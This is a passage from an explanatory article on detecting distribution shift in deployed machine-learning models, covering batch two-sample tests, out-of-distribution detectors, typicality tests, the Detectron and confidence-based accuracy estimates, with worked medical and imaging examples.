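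Halving the gap quadruples the number of examples needed, whereas testing 1,000 outputs instead of ten less than doubles it. It therefore matters most to find a number whose distribution the shift changes a lot. The share of affected inputs also matters, because unaffected inputs dilute the gap. With 1,000 images and tests on class probabilities, Rabanser and colleagues detected 84% of shifts that affected every eligible image, but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of them.

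### What a reduction can hide

Any reduction gives some different inputs the same summary, so a shift can move cases between those inputs without altering the summaries at all. Suppose a model estimates the risk of pneumonia from the number of symptoms a patient has, counting fever and cough equally:

| Symptoms | Source share | Target share | Actual risk of pneumonia | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
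| Neither | 25% | 25% | 2% | 2% |
| Fever only | 25% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Cough only | 25% | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Both | 25% | 25% | 60% | 60% |

In both populations, a quarter of patients get an estimate of 2%, half get 20% and a quarter get 60%. The outputs have exactly the same distribution, so no test on them can find the shift, however large the batch. A chi-squared test on fever alone would detect it easily, because the share of patients with fever has risen from 50% to 75%. With 100 patients in each batch, the p-value would typically be about 0.0003.

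The shift also hurts the model's performance. The model's estimate of 20% for patients with one symptom was correct on average in the source, but in the target all of these patients have only a fever, and their actual risk is 10%. This is a covariate shift because the risk for each combination of symptoms is unchanged.

Other reductions miss different shifts. If a corner is black in every source X-ray, its pixels have no variance, so principal components fitted to the source give them no weight. If a new scanner prints a label in that corner, the images' scores on those components don't change.

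Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct, but speculate that they are very unlikely unless someone causes them deliberately. That seems plausible for shifts that leave the summaries exactly unchanged. But a reduction can also shrink a shift without removing it, and the test then needs a much larger batch to detect it.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) provides evidence of this. It compared features from several networks, including the deployed diagnostic model and *self-supervised* networks, which learn from images without diagnoses. When the balance of men and women among chest X-ray patients changed, the self-supervised features detected the change better than the diagnostic model's features, especially when the shift was mild or the batch small. Training a model to diagnose disease does little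 to make it represent a patient's sex unless sex helps with the diagnosis. A change in disease prevalence, however, should directly affect the diagnostic model's outputs.

An analyst can therefore monitor both the outputs and a richer set of features. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a classifier's scores and an MMD test on its *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a network computes internally to represent an input. The MMD test can detect a change in the embeddings even when the distribution of scores stays the same.

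### Detection at ImageNet scale

MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, while the photograph collection ImageNet has 1,000. Testing every class probability then means running 1,000 tests on each batch. With a window of only ten new images, the gap in one of them would have to be about 0.7 to be significant. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, instead monitor a single number per image, the network's confidence:

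1. Score each source image by how strongly its class probabilities concentrate on a few classes.
2. Choose ten target shares, starting at 10%. For each one, find a confidence level that at least that share of the source population exceeds, with high probability.
3. For each window of new images, calculate the share above each confidence level.
4. Average the shortfalls across the ten levels, and raise an alarm if a t-test finds the result significantly above zero.

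If 40% of source images exceed some level but only 25% of a new window do, the shortfall at that level is 15 percentage points. It helps to check several levels because the shortfall can differ between them. In one window of 1,000 images from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures from outside ImageNet's classes, Bar-Shalom and colleagues found no shortfall at the 90% level and the largest shortfall near the 40% level.

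The experiments covered three networks and windows of 10 to 1,000 images, with shifts that included noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and two collections of unusual photographs. The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a shifted window a higher score than an unshifted one, so guessing would get 50%. With 50 images, the confidence method scored 94% or 95% on every network, while Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the class probabilities scored 82% to 89%. With 1,000 images, both scored at least 98%.

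AUROC measures how well a detector ranks windows, so these results don't show that a 5% significance level would produce only 5% false alarms. The method also counts only shortfalls, so it can't detect a shift that makes the network more confident or one that leaves the distribution of confidence unchanged, as in the pneumonia example above.

The method was also designed to be fast. It stores ten confidence levels and their bounds, so the time needed to check a window doesn't depend on the size of the source sample. In a simulated comparison with a million source examples, it took less than a thousandth of a second, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests took 95 seconds. A monitoring system could avoid much of that difference by sorting the source values once and storing them.

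Their results also show that embeddings work better in some cases and outputs in others. For ImageNet-O and windows of 20 images, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests scored 97% on the embeddings of a 50-layer network and 70% on its class probabilities. For a slight zoom-out and windows of 500 images, the same tests scored about 100% on the class probabilities and 27% on the embeddings, which is worse than guessing.

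### Results from 2025 and 2026

The detectors that Rabanser and colleagues compared are still in use. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) includes black-box shift detection and the domain classifier among its baselines, along with MMD using a learned kernel. *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) applies principal component analysis to windows of 200 embeddings. The choice of representation still matters, because the same samples can give different test results in different representations, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes.

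Most of the experiments described so far used simulated shifts. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, used aerial photographs from separately collected datasets, which differ in location and in how the images were taken. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on one dataset, then tested for shift in the features just before the output layer. The shift lowered accuracy, with an 18-layer network correctly classifying 98% of held-out images from its own dataset and 84% of those from one of the others.

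Almansour and Tonguz ran the tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. Detection generally improved with window size, but the tests differed greatly. With the 18-layer network and that same target dataset, the Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap, detected the shift in most windows of 16 images. A detector based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far two distributions differ, rarely did so at that size. The results also varied with the network and the target dataset, so they recommend choosing a detector under the conditions in which it will operate. The detection rate they report counts only shifted windows, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%. A trial to choose a detector should therefore include unshifted windows too.

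## How does testing a batch differ from flagging single unusual inputs?

A significant p-value for this month's admissions is evidence that the patient population has changed, but a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the model with the next patient. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* instead scores each input by how much it differs from the training data. If the score passes a threshold, the system rejects the input or refers it to a person. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives the example of a diagnostic system that, without OOD detection, would misdiagnose a disease missing from its training data.

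Rabanser and colleagues point out that their batch tests can't show whether any particular example is out of distribution. With only one new example, the problem becomes anomaly detection.

| | Batch test | OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the population changed? | Does this input resemble the training data? |
| Result | One p-value per batch | One score per input |
| Error measures | False-alarm rate and power | AUROC, false-positive rate at 95% detection |
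| Possible response | Investigate, collect labels or retrain | Reject the input or defer to a person |

AUROC works as it did for windows, but compares a random new input with a random familiar one. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of new inputs. Some papers instead report the share of new inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

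Some systems have to act on a single input before a batch can be collected. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, consider a car developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The sign is outside the conditions for which the developers argued the car is safe, so the car has to respond to that one sign. A rare European sign with few training images is within those conditions but may be just as unfamiliar to the model.

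### Rare new inputs and a new mix of familiar ones

Suppose a model was trained on X-rays of adults, and 10 of the next 1,000 X-rays show children, while the other 990 come from the same population as before. Whichever single number the analyst computes from each X-ray, the children can shift its cumulative distribution by at most 0.01. With two batches of 1,000, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs a gap of about 0.061 for significance, so it will rarely detect the change. Even if every child's value were more extreme than any adult's, the gap would reach significance only with about 37,000 X-rays in each batch.

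An OOD detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate would flag nine or ten of the children and about 50 adults, so a radiologist could review about 60 images instead of 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues likewise suggest that outlier detection may suit shifts that affect only a tenth of the data.

Only about one in six of these flags would be correct. With one child per 1,000 X-rays, only about one in 50 would be correct, even though the detector's AUROC and false-positive rate would be the same. Ma, Zou and Liu argue in *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers have concentrated on scores and neglected the rules for acting on them. They propose a rule that controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are wrong, as inputs arrive one after another. Keeping that rate at 10% in the first example would allow only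 about one false flag per 1,000 images, so the detector would have to catch the same number of children with a false-positive rate of about 0.1% instead of 5%.

In the outbreak example, by contrast, the share of patients with the symptom rises from 32% to 50%. With 1,000 patients in each batch, that gap of 0.18 is three times the threshold, so the batch test detects the shift. But patients with and without the symptom were both common in the training data, so an OOD detector has no basis for flagging anyone. A patient with the symptom gets the same score before and during the outbreak. Even the best possible score, designed with knowledge of both populations, would have an AUROC of only 0.59. The old model underestimates every patient's risk during the outbreak, and since none of the patients are unusual, referring unusual ones to a doctor wouldn't help.

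### Pooling scores over a batch

An OOD score gives each input one number, so an analyst can also run a batch test on the scores. The confidence method of Bar-Shalom and colleagues pools scores in this way. Disagreement tests do too, by counting the inputs on which models give different predictions.

Counting extreme scores detects rare new inputs better than comparing whole distributions does. Suppose a strict threshold flags 0.1% of adults and half of the children. An unshifted batch of 1,000 would produce about one flag, and the batch with ten children would produce about six. Four or more flags would be significant at the 5% level, and the shifted batch would reach that number about 90% of the time. The looser threshold used earlier would work much less well, because 59 flags are hard to distinguish from the 50 expected by chance.

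The p-value for a pooled batch doesn't identify the new inputs, although the analyst can still look at those with the highest scores. Like any reduction of the data, a score can hide a shift, and it may reveal little about the kind of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The detectors separated the familiar photographs well from several kinds of new image, including handwritten digits, butterflies and adversarially altered photographs. But scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily, and attempts to identify the kind were much less accurate.

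### Typicality tests

A *generative model* learns the distribution of its training inputs, and many such models can compute an input's *likelihood*, the probability density they assign to it. Flagging inputs with a low likelihood can miss unusual ones. Glow, a generative model, gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspect that this happens because the most probable inputs need not be typical ones.

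An input can be suspicious because its likelihood is too high, since the most probable outcome can be unlike nearly all samples. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but almost every actual sequence has roughly 600 heads. Similarly, a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d away from it. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, that distance is about 55.

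Nalisnick and colleagues turn this idea into a test for a batch of M inputs:

1. Compute the average of −log p(x) over the training data, where p(x) is the model's likelihood for input x.
2. Draw many batches of size M, with replacement, from held-out source data. For each one, record how far its average lies from the training average, in either direction.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these differences.
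4. Raise an alarm if the new batch's average differs by more than the threshold.

The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that the test detected. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and NotMNIST contains letters in various typefaces. PixelCNN is another generative model.

| Model and training data | New data | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42 | 100 | 100 |
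| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST letters | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

False alarms on unshifted batches ranged from 1% to 5%. Evidence too weak to judge two images was often conclusive for ten.

Reducing each input to a single score can hide a shift. PixelCNN gave letters and clothing almost the same distribution of likelihoods, so larger batches didn't help detect the letters. An MMD test with a kernel derived from the same model detected every batch of ten letters, but only 27% of the batches of ten digits. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images an average likelihood closer to the training average than the one it gave new faces. No threshold could reliably flag the CIFAR-10 images without flagging the faces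 too.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) applies a related idea to single inputs. It trains a network to turn random noise into realistic inputs, then runs the network backwards on a new input and tests whether the result looks like typical Gaussian noise. A single image contains thousands of values, which can be enough for a statistical test.

### Do OOD scores measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular scores for flagging unusual inputs don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. One such score is the classifier's highest class probability, which measures how sure the model is of its choice among the classes it knows. Another, the *Mahalanobis distance*, measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of the nearest class, relative to the usual spread.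 A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may be confident about an aeroplane if the aeroplane has features that distinguish the two animals.

Researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Confidence-based scores failed for a different reason. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a model is rightly unsure how to label them even though they are familiar. These scores distinguished such photographs from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a threshold on these scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of new ones on average.

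A perfect model of the familiar inputs wouldn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues consider familiar inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and new ones from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by the true density of the familiar ones treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left reaches 0.92 because it treats larger values as more unusual. The ideal score is the ratio of the new density to the familiar one, which can't be computed from the familiar data alone.

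Li and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies:

- *Outlier exposure* trains the model to be unsure about a collection of outside examples. It improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes.
- Adding an "unseen" class to the classifier worked only when the new inputs resembled the examples used to train that class.
- Larger models trained on more data did better, but a gap remained. Even for the largest, a classifier trained on the features of both familiar and new images couldn't fully separate them.

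Defenders of these scores could answer that a deployed system needs to avoid mistakes on inputs from any distribution, and that the model's uncertainty is relevant to that. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that the same scores can help predict misclassifications, and considers it more realistic to evaluate a system on familiar and new inputs together. The benefit can be small, however. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict properties of materials, withholding predictions for the inputs with the most anomalous scores. This removed large errors somewhat more often than withholding predictions at random, but achieved at most 37% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the errors. Results can also depend on the reference examples used to build a detector. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) reports that abstaining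 on inputs a score marks as uncertain can be worse than abstaining at random, and that which score fails varies between datasets.

Faulty benchmarks explain some poor results. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, on a collection of scanned documents. The benchmark treated memos as new, although both the model and the detector had been trained on memos as familiar data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. But correcting such errors didn't remove the problem that Li and colleagues describe. Across 19 clean settings, a classifier trained with labels for familiar and new inputs had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it.

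Another response is to give the detector a sample of the new inputs. *LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabelled data that mixes familiar and new inputs. A domain classifier works similarly, since its odds estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. In the outbreak, patients with the symptom are 0.50/0.32 ≈ 1.6 times as common as before, even though none of them is unusual. Using a sample comes closer to the ideal ratio, but the analyst first has to collect a batch.

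### Single images and windows in remote sensing

In their aerial-photograph study, Almansour and Tonguz compared the two approaches on the same shift. Besides the window tests described earlier, they ran six OOD detectors on single images. They used RESISC45 as the source dataset and kept only the classes it shared with each target dataset. The table shows results for the 18-layer network, with UC Merced as the target.

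| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Class outputs | 0.724 | 83.0% | 0.25 |
| MaxLogit | Class outputs | 0.726 | 83.4% | 0.15 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | 0.773 | 85.4% | 3.71 |
| NCI | Features | 0.726 | 88.0% | 0.67 |
| ReAct | Internal activations | 0.732 | 83.9% | 0.69 |
| ASH | Internal activations | 0.713 | 84.5% | 0.99 |

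The false-positive rates can be read in two ways, depending on which dataset counts as positive. Either catching 95% of target images would also flag more than 80% of familiar ones, or accepting 95% of familiar images would also accept more than 80% of target images. Either result would be of little use for deciding which images to reject. The network also classified 84% of the target images correctly, so rejecting all of them would discard mostly correct predictions.

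The window tests generally detected the shift better, and the AUROC figures help explain why. If the scores in both datasets follow Gaussian curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.77 corresponds to a gap of about 0.40 between their cumulative distributions. With a large source sample, this gap exceeds the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold, which is about 0.34 for a window of 16 images and 0.17 for a window of 64. The scores of a few dozen images can therefore together give strong evidence of a shift, even when the score is a poor guide to any single image.

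The comparison favours window tests in one respect, because every image in a shifted window came from the new dataset. If only one in 100 did, the windows would usually look unchanged. It's also unclear, without results for unshifted windows, how much of the advantage would remain if both approaches raised equally few false alarms. The timings leave out the wait for a window to fill, which depends on how quickly images arrive. A drone that takes one photograph per second would need 16 seconds to fill the smallest window, but could score each photograph within milliseconds.

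## How can one tell whether a detected shift harms the model?

Two-sample tests and OOD detectors examine inputs and don't measure whether the model's predictions have become worse. A *harmful shift* is one that lowers the deployed model's performance by more than a stated tolerance. If a model was right for 90% of source patients and the hospital tolerates a loss of five percentage points, a shift is harmful if it lowers accuracy below 85%.

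### Large harmless shifts and small harmful ones

Rabanser and colleagues found a clear but harmless shift in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. Their source data contained views from 0° to 175°, and their target data views from 180° to 355°. The tests detected this shift, and correctly found none when the researchers shuffled the angles before splitting the data. But the classifier recognized the objects about as well from the new angles as from the old ones.

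A shift can also harm the model without being detected, since tests on the inputs can't detect a conditional shift that leaves P(X) unchanged. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease in exactly the patients who have a certain symptom. In the source population, 90% of patients with the symptom are sick and 10% of the others are, so the model is right 90% of the time. If the two risks swap while the symptom stays as common as before, the model is right only 10% of the time. A milder shift, to risks of 70% and 30%, would still cut accuracy to 70%.

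Accuracy can also collapse after a small input shift with no change in P(Y|X). *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the source inputs are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, all with outcome 0, and the target inputs lie midway between them, all with outcome 1. A model that learns a single cutoff from the source data predicts 0 almost everywhere, so its accuracy falls from 100% to nearly zero. With 1,000 points in each population, the cumulative distributions differ by at most 0.001, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need about 3.7 million examples in each batch to detect this difference. The shift is small only by this measure, since the two populations share no inputs.

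### Why unlabelled data can't settle the question

In the earlier outbreak example, the symptom rose from 32% to 50% of patients, and three accounts fitted that rise equally well. The rule "diagnose the disease when the symptom is present" was right for 80% of source patients. Its accuracy in the target depends on which account is true:

| What changed | Accuracy in the target |
|---|---|
| Label shift: the disease became more common | 80% |
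| Covariate shift: the risk given the symptom stayed the same | 72% |
| An allergy season gave more healthy patients the symptom | 62% |

With a tolerance of five points, the shift is harmless if it is label shift and harmful otherwise. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy unless this information and the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible P(Y|X) for the target.

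P(Y|X) and the inputs together determine a classifier's accuracy. If the known facts don't determine P(Y|X), they don't determine the accuracy of some classifiers either. Suppose two different versions of P(Y|X), A and B, both fit those facts. A classifier could assign each input to the class whose probability under A exceeds its probability under B by the most. This classifier is more accurate if A is true than if B is, so the known facts don't determine its accuracy. Therefore, no method can estimate accuracy correctly for every kind of shift.

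Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough to determine P(Y|X) in the new data, given some conditions. Under covariate shift, the analyst can use *importance weighting*, which weights each labelled source case by the new frequency of its inputs divided by their old frequency. Patients with the symptom get a weight of 0.50/0.32 ≈ 1.56 and the others get 0.50/0.68 ≈ 0.74, which gives the 72% in the table. Under label shift, the weights depend on the diagnosis instead, with 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 for sick patients and 0.50/0.80 ≈ 0.63 for healthy ones, and the estimate is 80%. Assuming sparse joint shift, in which the outcome and a few inputs change together, can also make such estimates possible. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that label-free estimates commonly assume an unchanged P(Y|X), and considers settings where the population and the quality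 of the data change together.

Importance weighting also requires that every target input can occur in the source. Ben-David and colleagues give an example where this fails, using the same evenly spaced inputs but two possible targets, one where every outcome is 1 and one where every outcome is 0. The covariate-shift assumption holds for both, and the available data are identical. Any predictor learned from these data has error rates on the two targets that add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them. Their theorems concern learning a new predictor, but the example also shows that an existing one cannot be evaluated from such data, because a model that always predicts 0 is always wrong on the first target and always right on the second. Giving the target inputs a tiny probability in the source would technically restore the overlap, but a source sample of realistic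 size would almost never contain them.

### Labelling the inputs that look most like the target

Rabanser and colleagues suggest a heuristic that uses a few target labels. They train a domain classifier, pick the inputs it most confidently assigns to the target, and have someone label them. If the deployed model is often wrong on these inputs, they treat the shift as harmful.

This sample is biased by design. Suppose 10% of a hospital's new X-rays come from a portable scanner, and the model is right on 60% of those and 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 87%, three points below the source figure. But the domain classifier will rank the portable scans highest, so accuracy on the labelled sample will be 30 points below the source figure. The sample can also understate the harm. If the new scanner produces clear images while the meaning of a diagnosis changes for patients scanned on other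 machines, the sample will contain only cases the model still gets right.

Weighting can't correct the bias, because inputs further down the ranking could not have been selected. The method is more useful for finding what is new in the data, and for checking whether the model performs well on it, than for estimating overall accuracy.

### Training models to disagree

Another approach looks for target inputs on which the source data leave the right prediction open. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, call their method the Detectron. It checks N unlabelled target inputs as follows:

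1. Train a new model of the same type as the deployed one. It should predict the known outcomes in the source data but contradict the deployed model on the N target inputs. Each target input has a weight of 1/(N + 1), so contradicting the deployed model on all of them counts for less than getting one source case right.
2. Set aside the inputs on which the new model succeeded in disagreeing. Train another model to disagree on the remaining ones, and continue up to a maximum of five models.
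3. Calculate the *disagreement rate*, which is the share of the N inputs on which at least one new model contradicts the deployed one.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with N held-out source inputs in place of the target inputs, 100 times in all. This gives the distribution of disagreement rates without a shift.
5. Raise an alarm if the target's rate is higher than 95% of the source rates.

A new model can hardly disagree with the deployed one on target inputs that resemble the source data without also making mistakes on source cases. If the target inputs don't resemble the source data, the new model can disagree freely, and the deployed model's accuracy on source data is little reason to trust its predictions on the target. A variant computes the *entropy* of the models' averaged class probabilities, which is high when the predictions are spread over several classes, and compares source and target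 entropies with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10.1, on tissue slides from several hospitals (Camelyon17) and on heart-disease records from several countries. The table shows the percentage of 100 target samples in which each method detected the shift at the 5% significance level, for samples of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
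|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |
| Entropy of ordinary models trained separately | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| Black-box shift detection | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 | 13 / 22 / 46 |
| Domain classifier | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24 / 10 / 5 | 42 / 62 / 69 | 9 / 12 / 27 |

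These results are impressive for such small samples, but they test whether shifts can be detected, not whether harmful shifts can be told apart from harmless ones. The null hypothesis in the experiments was P = Q, and all three shifts substantially lowered the deployed model's performance. A trial on something like COIL-100, where no alarm should be raised, would be more informative. There is some indirect evidence that disagreement tracks errors. On CIFAR-10.1, the deployed model was more accurate on the inputs that remained after each round, so the new models tended to disagree first where it was wrong.

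The method also assumes covariate shift. If patients with the symptom and patients without it swap risks, the target inputs still look like source inputs, so the disagreement rate stays normal. The method requires a lot of training, and the original training data must still be available, which *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* lists as a constraint on shift detectors in general.

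### A flaw in the Detectron's training loss

The Detectron trains the new model with a smooth loss because the number of disagreements doesn't vary smoothly with a model's probabilities, so it can't be maximized directly. This loss rewards the new model for spreading its probability evenly over every class except the one the deployed model chose. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that the loss is *inconsistent* when there are more than two classes, meaning that a model can minimize it perfectly, with unlimited data, and still miss disagreements it should have found.

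Suppose, for example, that there are five classes and that, on some input, the target data pull the new model towards disagreement twice as strongly as the source data pull it towards agreement. The new model should disagree with the deployed model on this input. But the loss is lowest when the new model gives the deployed model's class a probability of 1/3 and each of the other four 1/6, so its top choice is still the deployed model's class.

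Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the new model gives to the deployed model's class. The loss doesn't depend on how the new model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. In the example, the new model can put the remaining two-thirds on one other class and so disagree with the deployed model, but sharing it equally among the other four classes gives the same loss and no disagreement. Marchant and colleagues state a proof that the loss is consistent for any number of classes, but the example suggests that this needs a further condition.

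The new loss still did better in their experiment. They repeated the heart-disease test with five levels of severity instead of two classes, because the two losses are equivalent with only two classes. Over 500 repetitions, the AUROC for telling shifted from unshifted samples rose from 0.82 to 0.91 with 10 inputs, from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20, and from 0.995 to 1.00 with 50. The experiment used one dataset and one type of model. The original heart-disease results used two classes, so the flaw does not affect them.

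### Estimating accuracy from confidence or agreement

Several methods skip the test and estimate target accuracy directly. The simplest averages the model's confidence, meaning its highest class probability for each input. This works if the model is *calibrated* on the target, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model calibrated on the source may not be calibrated on the target. In the outbreak example, a model that learned the source probabilities exactly has an average confidence of 72% on the target. This matches its accuracy under covariate shift, but underestimates it under label shift and overestimates it in the allergy season.

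Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which estimates target accuracy without assuming that the model's probabilities are correct. The analyst chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model is right on 90% of them, for example, 90% must lie above the threshold. The estimated target accuracy is then the share of target cases above the same threshold. The analyst can measure confidence by the highest class probability or by negative entropy, which takes all the class probabilities into account.

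An agreement-based estimate uses two models trained on the same data from different random starting points, and takes the share of target inputs on which they disagree as the error rate. The estimate fails when both models make the same mistakes, as models trained on the same data often do. For example, when the symptom rises to 50% of patients, two models that both diagnose from it would still agree on every patient. The estimated accuracy would be 100%, but the diagnoses would be right for only 80%, 72% or 62% of patients, depending on which of the three accounts is true.

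Garg and colleagues compared the methods on many datasets after adjusting the models' confidence on source data. The table shows how many percentage points the estimates were from the true target accuracy, on average. The ATC column uses negative entropy.

| Target data | Average confidence | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificially altered images | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, naturally different images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
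| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| MNIST, other digit collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Objects, same subtypes as in training | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row, but its errors were large on the object datasets, which come from ImageNet's class hierarchy. On new subtypes, such as kinds of chair absent from training, its average error was 18 points, which is too large to check a tolerance of five. Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple model with one reliable feature and one that only correlates with the outcome. In that model, ATC stays accurate no matter how the correlation changes, but it overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature's range shrinks.

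*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise under shift while predictions are consistently wrong, and adds a large pretrained model as a second opinion. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls accuracy estimation without labels an open problem and attempts only to rank models. Its ranking of six chest X-ray models correlated at up to 0.94 with their true order at other hospitals, but even the best of the six may perform unacceptably.

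### Labelling a small random sample

If the analyst can obtain some target labels, a random sample measures the error rate without any assumption about the shift. With n labelled cases and a true error rate e, the observed rate has a standard error of √(e(1 − e)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way:

| True error rate | 100 labels | 400 labels | 1,600 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
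| 10% | ±5.9 points | ±2.9 points | ±1.5 points |
| 20% | ±7.8 points | ±3.9 points | ±2.0 points |
| 50% | ±9.8 points | ±4.9 points | ±2.5 points |

The precision of an estimated error rate depends on the number of labels and hardly on the size of the population, so 400 labels are about as informative for a million patients as for 10,000. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many labels. For very low error rates and small samples, an exact binomial interval is more reliable than the normal approximation, which is poor when only a few errors are expected.

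Suppose the source error rate is 10% and the hospital tolerates up to 15%. Under a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level, the shift counts as harmful if the model is wrong on at least 22 of 100 patients, or at least 73 of 400. If the true error rate has risen to 20%, the test detects the harm about 35% of the time with 100 labels and about 83% of the time with 400. A hundred labels are therefore enough to detect a disastrous failure such as the swapped risks, but too few to rule out a ten-point rise in the error rate.

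Rabanser and colleagues report that a good approximation of target accuracy takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the total sample size, which would be 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. But at an error rate of 20%, even a random sample of ten would leave an uncertainty of about 25 percentage points, and their selected samples are also biased.

The sample has to be random. Hospitals often confirm a diagnosis only in patients doctors already suspect are ill, and a model's error rate among those patients may differ from its overall rate. But a random sample contains few members of small groups. If 5% of patients are children, a random sample of 400 patients will include about 20 children, too few to reveal anything but a drastic failure. The analyst can sample more children and then weight their results down to match their share of all patients. This works because, unlike in the domain-classifier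 ranking, every patient has a known chance of selection.

A hospital that repeats the check every month needs a sequential test of risk, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), to control false alarms. It should also collect labels without waiting for an input test to raise an alarm, because an input test would never detect the shift in the swapped-risk example.

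## How can a stream of data be tested repeatedly without false alarms piling up?

A hospital that tests each week's admissions for shift at the 5% level runs 52 tests a year. If nothing shifts and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%, and the average number of false alarms is 2.6.

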